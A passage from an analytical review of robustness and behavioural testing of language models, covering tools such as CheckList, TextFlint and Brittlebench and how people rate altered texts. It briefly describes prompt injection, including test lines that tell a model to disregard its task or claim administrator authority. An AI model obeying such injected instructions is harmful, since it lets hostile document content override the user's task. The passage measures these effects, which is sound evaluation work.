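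Perspective did best overall, but it labelled nearly all the negated hate and most of the quotations hateful. A website that relied on it to remove posts could have silenced the people who were defending the targeted groups. (The exact figures depend on the researchers' decision to treat a Perspective score of 50% or more as hateful. A higher cutoff would have flagged fewer harmless posts but missed more hate.)

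SiftNinja labelled almost everything harmless, as the contrasting cases show, so its 96.2% on negated hate is not evidence that it could handle negation. Total accuracy is also a poor summary here. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a model that labelled every case hateful would score about 69%, more than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%).

The suite also showed that the BERT model trained on the smaller set of tweets protected some groups less well than others. It classified 34.9% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with 69–74% for each of the other six groups, although the sentences differed only in the name of the group.

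A developer can run HateCheck without spending days writing templates. Röttger and colleagues recommend using it alongside a test set of real posts. They also suggest adding training examples that resemble the failed cases, and later researchers tried this.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, with some changes because most of those languages have no equivalent of English reclaimed slurs. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used the 36,582 multilingual cases to test ChatGPT.

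### Are developers still using these tools?

When Robustness Gym came out, its co-developer Nazneen Rajani said in VentureBeat's *Salesforce researchers release framework to test NLP model robustness* that she hoped it would make robustness testing a standard part of machine learning. The latest version listed in Safety CLI's *Robustnessgym* dates from September 2021, eight months after the launch. TextFlint's code last changed in September 2022, according to a March 2025 record, Ecosyste.ms' *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*. In spring 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed CheckList's last change as January 2024 and counted about 2,000 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users. Stars indicate interest, but not how many people run the software.

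CheckList is old, but its test suites are easy to reuse. According to its GitHub page, a developer runs a new model on the saved texts and puts the predictions in a file, from which CheckList calculates the failure rates. A team could do this before every release. Goel and colleagues recommend such *regression testing* to make sure that changing a model doesn't break something that used to work. But CheckList's interactive reports don't work in JupyterLab or Colab, two widely used programming environments.

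CheckList's ideas have lasted better than its code. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) adapted CheckList's capabilities to test prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 examples for each of two tasks. The paper also describes DeepEval, an open-source tool that lets developers test LLM applications much as they test ordinary Python code. DeepEval has more than 14 measures, including ones for bias and made-up content, so it evaluates the quality of an answer as well as whether the answer changes.

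Many developers now build applications around an LLM that someone else trained, so they also have to test prompts and the surrounding code. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and Stuart-Verner (2025) studied reports by 99 university students who had built such applications. The students commonly tested their applications by hand, wrote unit tests, and revised their prompts when the output was poor. Professional teams may work more systematically.

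*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a more formal approach for agents, which are LLM systems that can take actions such as running commands. The software records each step an agent takes and checks it automatically. It can also replace the LLM with prepared responses, so that a test gives the same result every time. Such tests help developers find faults in the surrounding code but can't reveal faults in the LLM itself. The method's developers have made it part of their standard agent framework. Their evaluation was qualitative, and they say a large comparison of development with and without the tests would provide stronger evidence.

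The broadest recent survey is by Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, and found these kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests | 49.7% |
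| Prompt injection and similar attacks | 5.1% |

The conventional tests mostly check ordinary code, for example whether a program saves its settings. The evaluations are closer to behavioural tests. Some in Google's Gemini CLI, for example, check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. Only eight projects had tests for attacks such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file redirect the agent.

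About half of these projects therefore test what the model does as well as the code around it, although the survey doesn't count CheckList-style tests separately. It also records only whether a project's public files contain tests, so it may miss private tests and include tests that developers rarely run.

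## Which failures have the tests found, and do current models still show them?

The early toolkits found models that failed almost every case of some very simple tests. Stronger models no longer show several of these weaknesses, but typos still lower the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because researchers have seldom run an old test suite on a new model.

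### Sentences that models got wrong in 2020 and 2021

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services with CheckList in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. The services did worst when a negation at the end of a sentence reversed a negative expectation, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," which should be rated positive or neutral. Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed every such case, and Google's failed 90.4%. The table gives failure rates in percent.

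| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative expectation reversed at the end | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Writer's opinion has changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Writer disagrees with other people | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Place name swapped | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Person's name swapped | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
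| Random link or username added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

The two research models did better than the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require a neutral answer. This surprised Ribeiro and colleagues, because the companies advertised their services for social media, while the research models had learned sentiment only from film reviews. By 2020, RoBERTa had largely overcome the weakness on late negation that the commercial services still showed, failing only 7.2% of cases. BERT had trained on the same reviews, so RoBERTa probably did better because its earlier training used far more general text.

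BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate at detecting duplicate questions, better than people on the same benchmark. But on pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same thing, BERT failed 65.8% of the time and RoBERTa 98.6%. Other weaknesses affected only one model. BERT always treated a question about a person's life "before becoming an agent" as a duplicate of one about their life "after becoming an agent", a mistake RoBERTa never made.

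A larger BERT model had a high F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. But when given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor, it answered "Mark", and it failed every case of this kind. It also followed stereotypes, naming the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time for passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is". When the man was the doctor, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time.

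All of these sentences come from templates, so a 100% failure rate may reflect a single sentence pattern that is rare in real text.

TextFlint's results cover more models and start from existing datasets. Gui and colleagues ran 95 models on the altered data, in more than 67,000 evaluations. These are some of the results for BERT-base, as accuracy for the reviews and inference and as F1 for the other tasks:

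| Task | Change to the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about one item in a restaurant review | Reverse the opinion of that item (RevTgt) | 90.44 | 37.17 |
| Finding names | Join several texts together | 91.43 | 89.91 |
| Finding names | Replace names with names from another category | 91.42 | 44.42 |
| Reading comprehension | Move the answer within the passage | 87.68 | 87.25 |
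| Reading comprehension | Add a distracting sentence | 87.09 | 32.47 |
| Natural language inference | Change the numbers | 82.97 | 49.16 |

RevTgt reverses the correct answer, so a model that always kept its original answer would score at most about 10%. BERT-base evidently responded to the new opinion in some reviews but still got most of the reviews wrong.

Joining texts and moving answers barely hurt the models' performance. Gui and colleagues suggest that general changes like these may miss the main weaknesses of a task. They also conclude that most of the models are almost unusable in real scenarios. That conclusion is too strong, because the results don't show how often users write such texts.

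### GPT-3.5 on the same edits

In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023), Chen, Ye and colleagues at Fudan University, where TextFlint was developed, used it to test OpenAI's models. They applied 66 of its transformations to 21 datasets with about 116,000 examples. They concentrated on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and gave it either no worked examples or a few in the prompt. The older models they compared it with had trained on thousands of examples of each task.

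The clearest improvement was in reading comprehension. With three worked examples, text-davinci-003 fell from 89.6 to 68.0 F1 when the passage contained a distracting sentence, a loss of about 22 points. BERT lost 55 points, and LUKE, the best of the models trained on the task, lost 38. One likely reason is that a model trained on SQuAD learns shortcuts that work on SQuAD, such as choosing the sentence that most resembles the question. The older GPT-3 model text-davinci-001 also lost only about 20 points, so the improvement did not begin with GPT-3.5.

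GPT-3.5 was still fragile on other tasks. Its average performance fell by up to 35.74% on natural language inference and 43.59% on sentiment analysis. Chen and colleagues also found it more sensitive to changed numbers than models trained on the task. Some of its errors had more to do with the instructions than with the text. On film reviews, for example, it often answered "neutral" when the only permitted labels were "positive" and "negative".

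*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated RevTgt on restaurant reviews. The score of text-davinci-003, which was given no worked examples, fell from 89.38% to 54.60%. This is higher than BERT-base's 37.17% but lower than the 62.59% of BERT+aspect, a version of BERT that also receives the name of the item in question. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different numbers of reviews.

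Newer GPT models were not consistently better. The older text-davinci-001 scored 63.40% on the same altered reviews, almost nine points more than text-davinci-003. On other kinds of task, Ye and colleagues found that the GPT models they compared were about equally robust, even though some were more capable. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. When extra opinions about other things followed the review, text-davinci-003 averaged 55.25%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, presumably across the three prompts tried.

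### Failure rates for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2

Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests with LLMorph on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. They took 1,000 texts from each of four datasets and applied 36 metamorphic relations. The failure rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2, with an average of 18%. The researchers checked a sample of the reported failures by hand and found that 62% were real.

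The choice of task and edit mattered more than the choice of model. Failure rates ranged from 12% for question answering to 32% for relation extraction, the task of stating how two people or things in a text are connected. The rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%:

| Change to the input | What the answer should do | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay the same | 10% |
| Change capital letters | Stay the same | 10% |
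| Add spaces | Stay the same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Stay the same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Stay the same | 19% |
| Add keyboard mistakes | Stay the same | 21% |
| Add a negation | Change | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Change | 39% |
| Swap two entities with a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Reverse | 80% |

The first row is a baseline in which the input didn't change. The models still failed 10% of these tests, either because they gave a different answer the second time or because the software didn't recognise two answers as equivalent. The 10% failure rate for changed capitals is therefore no evidence that capitals matter, but the 21% for keyboard mistakes suggests a real effect. The comparison is rough because some relations have more tests from the easier tasks than others. The 80% in the last row probably overstates the problem, because two entities can be related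 in more than one way and the software may count a valid answer as a failure.

Cho and colleagues also reran the 99,099 failed tests nine times. The models failed 62% of these tests in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% in all ten. Most of the failures are therefore repeatable, but a developer who runs each test once will also record many that are not.

The models may have seen the datasets during training, which could make the failure rates too low. Cho and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes gave suspiciously good answers to badly garbled text.

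### How much accuracy GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 lose

Unlike LLMorph, which counts failed tests, Brittlebench measures the loss of accuracy. In the October 2026 version, Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GPQA for knowledge and science, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and MathQA and LogiQA for mathematics and logic. They also used two with open answers, HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for school mathematics.

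They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The edits fall into four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt
- augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging edit in each group. The figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

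| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
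| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by more than 21 points but barely affects the two commercial models. Those models have improved much less on word-level changes, which lowered GPT-5's accuracy about as much as that of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024.

The last column averages four worst-case losses, not typical ones. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 with very little reasoning before each answer because many evaluators use this setting to save computing power. They expect the model to do better with more reasoning.

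The paper's headline figure, a maximum drop of about 21%, is close to Llama 3.1 8B's loss from padding. An earlier version of the paper gave a maximum of 12%, so quotations of the figure need to name the version. Neither maximum describes the strongest models. Some other conditions caused larger drops. Padding lowered accuracy by up to 27.34% when the prompt included worked examples, and some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45%.

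Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after every edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a single swap between two neighbouring models, which still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, so the order hardly changed. Putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt disrupted it much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. The 63% also has no baseline for how often two closely matched models would swap places on a different sample of questions.

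### Word choice and memorised questions

Paraphrases lowered most models' scores only slightly in Brittlebench, but other studies found large drops when questions were reworded. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes of vocabulary and sentence structure separately on 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used Llama 3.3 70B to either replace words with synonyms or rearrange the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

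| Benchmark | Drop with synonyms | Drop with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, a clinical test (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. Their example suggests another explanation for part of the MMLU result. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the version with synonyms changes the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, so a psychology student would also find the new question harder. In SQuAD, where the software had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, synonyms lowered performance less than half as much.

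*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. It attributes much of this to memorisation, and a separate test found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. Some memorisation is plausible, since MMLU has been public since 2020. But in law and ethics a near-synonym can also change the meaning of a question, so the size of the drop alone can't show that a model had memorised the original. The paper also ranks the humanities, which would normally include ethics, as the least contaminated subjects.

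Large drops in score need not change how models rank. Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms barely changed the MMLU ranking of their 23 models, because most of them lost similar amounts. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.98. The rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA were less stable, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.89. On SQuAD, for instance, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 8th place to 12th with synonyms.

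### Do size and reasoning make models more robust?

Larger models do better against some edits but not others. This was already true in 2021, when Gui and colleagues tested ALBERT, a family of models related to BERT, on edited natural language inference questions. When they added an irrelevant sentence, the smallest ALBERT scored 53.6% and the largest 79.1%. When they changed the numbers in the questions, the smallest scored 49.4% and the largest 46.8%.

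In Brittlebench, larger Llama models handled padding much better than smaller ones, but handled word-level changes only slightly better. The Qwen models didn't improve steadily with size, since padding reduced the 8B model's performance more than twice as much as the 4B model's.

Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (size and the drop caused by synonyms had a correlation of 0.84), but tended to lose less on SQuAD and AMEGA. The MMLU correlation is misleading because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. On the original questions, Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The twelve models that scored above 70% all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, with no clear relation to size. The results therefore suggest that size doesn't protect a model from changed vocabulary, but they are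 weaker evidence that it makes the problem worse.

Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to work through each question step by step, a method known as *chain-of-thought* prompting, and applied three of the most damaging word-level edits. The reasoning made the model more accurate on both the original and edited questions, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled. But the drop in accuracy caused by the edits shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points, or about 15%. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning itself, according to a GPT-5 judge.

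Golsefid got a better result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems was 98.0%, and its stability score on versions with typos was 98.9%. Reasoning may partly explain this, but the tests were also easier, because school mathematics is simple for such a model and Golsefid used language models to discard altered problems whose meaning seemed to have changed. Neither study compares the same model with long and short reasoning on the same edits across a wide range of tasks, which would be the most direct test of whether reasoning helps.

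### What has faded and what persists

Golsefid's results, published in August 2026, show which edits still cause problems when the task is easy. The first row of the table gives ordinary accuracy, and the other rows give a stability score that gives larger edits more weight. All figures are percentages.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
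| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Distracting sentences severely reduced BERT's reading comprehension scores but hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash here. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but these results and GPT-3.5's smaller losses make a real improvement likely. The improvement doesn't extend to every model. Irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 21 points, although they didn't affect the weaker Phi-4-mini.

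It is less certain whether current models still show the negation failures of 2020. RoBERTa's low failure rate suggests that better training can remove them, and current models are far more capable than RoBERTa. But none of these later studies repeats CheckList's test with the negation at the end. LLMorph's closest relation adds a negation and counts an unchanged answer as a failure, so its 27% failure rate includes cases where the answer didn't need to change.

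Typos are still a problem for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on harder questions. All four models Golsefid tested also did worse with conflicting instructions, where a line at the end of the problem suggests the wrong operation, tells the model to disregard the task, or claims an administrator's authority. The expected answer is still the solution to the original problem. Following the added line may not always be a failure, since a user who writes "ignore the above" might mean it. It matters more when the line comes from a document the user has asked the model to read.

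The most striking weakness was with problems that rest on an impossible premise. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini noticed the impossibility in only 7–8% of cases, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Golsefid's prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have encouraged this, but with the same prompt the models recognised when a problem lacked necessary information 92–95% of the time. Phi-4-mini, the least accurate of the four, noticed 47% of the impossible premises, so greater capability does not seem to solve the problem.

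## Do people accept the generated text as natural and faithful?

A developer learns little from a model's failure on a generated text if people can't make sense of the text or would no longer give the expected answer. TextFlint's raters scored its altered texts almost as highly as the originals, whereas raters in studies of adversarial attacks rejected many of the altered texts. These results are hard to compare because the researchers asked raters different questions and the programs selected edits differently.

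### Four questions for raters

Raters can judge whether a text is grammatical, is plausible, looks altered, and keeps the original meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates three of these criteria with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "compare" to "compares" makes the line ungrammatical. Replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that the line has been altered. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" leaves a fluent line with a different meaning. A text can also be grammatical but implausible, like AutoTestForge's sentence about welcoming an aircraft seat.

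None of the four questions directly covers whether the expected answer still holds, which matters most for a behavioural test. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a text's meaning, but it changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Conversely, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline changes the meaning but not the sentiment.

### TextFlint's ratings

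Gui and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation in each task, about 50,000 texts in all. Three native speakers, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated the texts from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and plausibility. A plausible text was one that seemed natural, logical and meaningful in its context. The table shows some average ratings before and after the transformation.

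| Task | Change to the text | Plausibility | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | Join several texts together | 4.14 → 3.54 | 3.84 → 3.81 |
| Finding names | Replace names with names from another category | 3.48 → 3.44 | 3.41 → 3.32 |
| Finding names | Replace abbreviations with their full forms | 3.73 → 3.66 | 3.77 → 3.54 |
| Sentiment | Use a double negative | 3.26 → 3.37 | 3.59 → 3.49 |
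| Reading comprehension | Add scanning errors, such as "l1ke" for "like" | 3.36 → 3.30 | 3.76 → 3.41 |
| Reading comprehension | Swap words for synonyms | 3.36 → 3.51 | 3.76 → 3.70 |
| Reading comprehension | Swap words for antonyms | 3.36 → 3.23 | 3.76 → 3.64 |

Most ratings changed little. Joining texts lowered plausibility because the sentences no longer followed from one another, although each was still grammatical. Scanning errors mainly lowered grammaticality. Gui and colleagues conclude that people find the altered texts acceptable and that the test results are therefore persuasive. They also use the ratings as a basis for the confidence score that TextFlint attaches to each result.

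That conclusion is stronger than the ratings support. The original texts averaged only about 3.1 to 4.2 for plausibility, so a score close to the original's is not necessarily high. Gui and colleagues suggest that the reading-comprehension passages scored low because they are hard to judge, being long and full of specialist terms. Raters who struggle to judge the originals may also miss damage to the altered versions.

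In the name-finding task, the average plausibility of the unaltered text also varied between samples, from 3.48 to 3.73 across four of them. This range is wider than most of the changes in the table, so small rises and falls mean little. The original sample for joined texts scored unusually high, at 4.14, and its altered version scored 3.54, about the same as the other originals. The drop of 0.6 may therefore exaggerate the damage done by joining texts.

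An average can also hide a minority of ruined texts. Suppose 100 texts average 3.7, and a transformation turns ten typical ones into nonsense that scores 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by only 0.27. The drop of 0.35 for scanning errors could mean that every text became slightly worse or that about one in eight became unreadable. To tell which, a tester would need the share of texts below some minimum score.

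Most importantly, neither scale measures whether the original label is still correct for the changed text. Swapping words for antonyms can reverse a passage's meaning, yet it lowered plausibility by only 0.13 and grammaticality by 0.12. The ratings are reasonable evidence that most of TextFlint's output is readable, but not that its expected answers are correct.

### Asking about meaning

Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two synonym-swapping attacks meant to preserve meaning. For each attack and dataset, they showed ten raters 100 altered reviews that had fooled a model, alongside the originals. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

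One review said that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The wording of the question matters here because Mechanical Turk's ready-made questionnaire asks how *similar* two sentences are, and Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. These two versions are similar but express different opinions. Even with the clearer question, only about five of the ten raters typically chose the same answer, so a study with two or three raters could easily get a different result.

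The researchers then asked raters whether single film-review sentences were real or computer-altered. The raters were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They judged 43% of TextFooler's sentences to be real and 19% of the real sentences to be altered.

Finally, Morris and colleagues made TextFooler stricter. They required much greater similarity between the original and replacement words and between the original and edited sentences, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. Average ratings of how well the edits preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on three datasets, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five datasets. This suggests that much of the attack's success depended on poor edits. The fall overstates how much, because a strict similarity threshold also removes good edits, as *BERT is Robust! A Case Against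 Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out. Raters in that study accepted some swaps that fell below these thresholds.

Hauser and colleagues had raters judge individual word swaps, 100 from each of four attacks on BERT. Raters saw the original and changed versions with the surrounding words and the swap highlighted, then scored from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and the share was lower for the other three attacks.

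An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count the altered text as valid only if every swap is. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, they estimate:

share of valid texts = sum of p(i) × qⁱ over all i

If each swap has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), for example, a text with two swaps has about a 6% chance of being valid, and one with three has about a 1% chance. An estimated 96–99% of the successful attacks are invalid.

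The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that this is false but argue that their estimate, if anything, overstates the share of valid texts, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with many changes. But the estimate could also be too low, because some texts may contain mostly words with good synonyms and others hardly any. If the swaps in each text were either all valid or all invalid, roughly a quarter of TextFooler's texts could be valid. The ratings of single swaps are therefore better evidence than the 96–99% figure.

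### Asking for the label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger study with 378 participants. They applied nine word-substitution attacks to film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order. For each text, they labelled the sentiment, rated the clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

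Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. Because they also disagreed with the labels of about 11% of the originals, the attacks caused about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on the altered texts. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. They also found the altered texts less clear, giving them an average of 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

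Four of the attacks are the same ones that Hauser and colleagues tested:

| Attack | Swaps that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts with the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Texts judged altered (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

The texts came from different datasets, so the columns aren't exactly comparable, but the large differences between them are informative. People said most of TextFooler's swaps changed the meaning, yet they labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals. A review can lose much of its sense and still be clearly favourable. The estimate that nearly all attacks are invalid is therefore far too pessimistic for a sentiment test. It would be more relevant to a test of translation or summarisation,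 where details matter.

BAE's texts, by contrast, were the least suspicious of the four, but people labelled them positive or negative with little more accuracy than guessing. BAE takes its replacement words from a language model that predicts which words fit the context. As with CheckList's word suggestions, a word can fit the sentence and still reverse its sentiment. BAE also requires the original and altered sentences to be highly similar according to an automatic measure, but this evidently did not prevent such reversals.

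Participants were also good at finding the edits. They identified 45% of the changed words in texts they had judged altered, and 52% when they knew how many to look for. These figures may not apply to typical attacks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately showed lightly and heavily edited texts in roughly equal numbers. Heavier editing made texts more suspicious and less clear, but it did not measurably affect whether people chose the correct label.

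Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors, but this looks like a mistake. The questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors, and the researchers may have read the answers backwards. In a later part of the study, participants compared altered texts with the originals and said whether the attack had introduced errors. The attack with the lowest reported rate of errors in the first part, BERT-Attack (23.7%), had the highest in the second (55.4%), while CLARE went from the highest (53.8%) to the lowest (16.4%). Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.9, which would be very strange if both measured errors. If the first answers are reversed, people were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

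### How many texts did human filtering remove?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human labels to build a benchmark of altered texts. They ran a range of attacks on five language tasks, then used software to keep only the texts that fooled all three models they used and had no more than 15% of their words changed. Five trained annotators labelled each remaining text. Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four annotators agreed and their label matched the original.

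They report that around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead people. Their own breakdown doesn't support this, because the software removed most of the texts before anyone read them. These are the averages for word-level attacks on three of the tasks:

| Task | Removed by software | Removed by people | Rejected, as a share of the texts people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 77.6% | 12.0% | 53% |
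| Duplicate questions | 84.7% | 10.3% | 68% |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 71% |

A text that fools two models out of three may be valid, so the last column is more relevant. It ranges from 53% to 71% across all five tasks. Annotators rejected more texts by disagreeing with one another than by agreeing on a different label, so this figure is not simply the share of wrong labels.

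The rule would also reject some unaltered texts. On the original examples, the annotators were individually right 89.2% of the time for film reviews and 80.4% for inference. If each has an accuracy a and their errors are independent, the chance that at least four out of five are right is:

a⁵ + 5a⁴(1 − a)

This gives 91% for film reviews and 75% for inference, so the rule would remove about 9% and 25% of unaltered texts. The attacks clearly made the texts worse, but part of the rejection rate is due to the difficulty of the task.

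Annotators rejected typos much less often than synonyms. Of the film reviews that reached them, they rejected about 22% of those altered by TextBugger, which misspells words, and 63% of those altered by TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Readers can usually recover the original word from a misspelling, even though it looks wrong, but a bad synonym may give no clue to the word it replaced.

Wang and colleagues did not apply this filter to CheckList's tests. They assumed that handwritten templates and inserted links or usernames were valid, either by definition or because people had already checked them. This is plausible for a harmless link at the end of a review, but the high rejection rates they report therefore cannot be used to judge CheckList.

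### How far do these findings apply to fixed transformations?

An attack selects its edits by their effect on the model. A good model should change its answer when an edit reverses the sentiment, so the search tends to pick out edits that really do change the correct answer. For example, suppose that 10% of the possible swaps reverse a review's sentiment. The model changes its answer for 90% of these and for 5% of the harmless ones. Then:

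share of reversals among successful swaps = (0.10 × 0.90)/(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

A fixed transformation that picked swaps at random would reverse only 10% of the reviews. Looking only at a test's failures introduces the same selection, so the failures can contain a higher share of invalid texts than the full test. Attacks also keep adding edits until the model makes a mistake. On film reviews, TextFooler changed about 19% of the words in the texts that fooled BERT.

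The rejection rates for attacks therefore can't be applied to TextFlint or CheckList as a whole, but some causes of bad edits are the same. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which TextFlint also uses for some of its swaps. Raters accepted 21% of PWWS's swaps when they saw only the two words, but 13% when they saw them in context, because WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. A fixed transformation that ignores context can introduce the same error, although removing a space or changing "will not" to "won't" does not carry this risk.

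### NL-Augmenter's review

NL-Augmenter relied on reviewers instead of ratings of its output. In the project's later phase, each contributor was paired with three others for cross-review, and the organisers then did a final review. This could catch faulty code and misleading examples. But the review criteria mainly concerned the code and the idea behind it, so acceptance doesn't guarantee that most of a transformation's output reads well.

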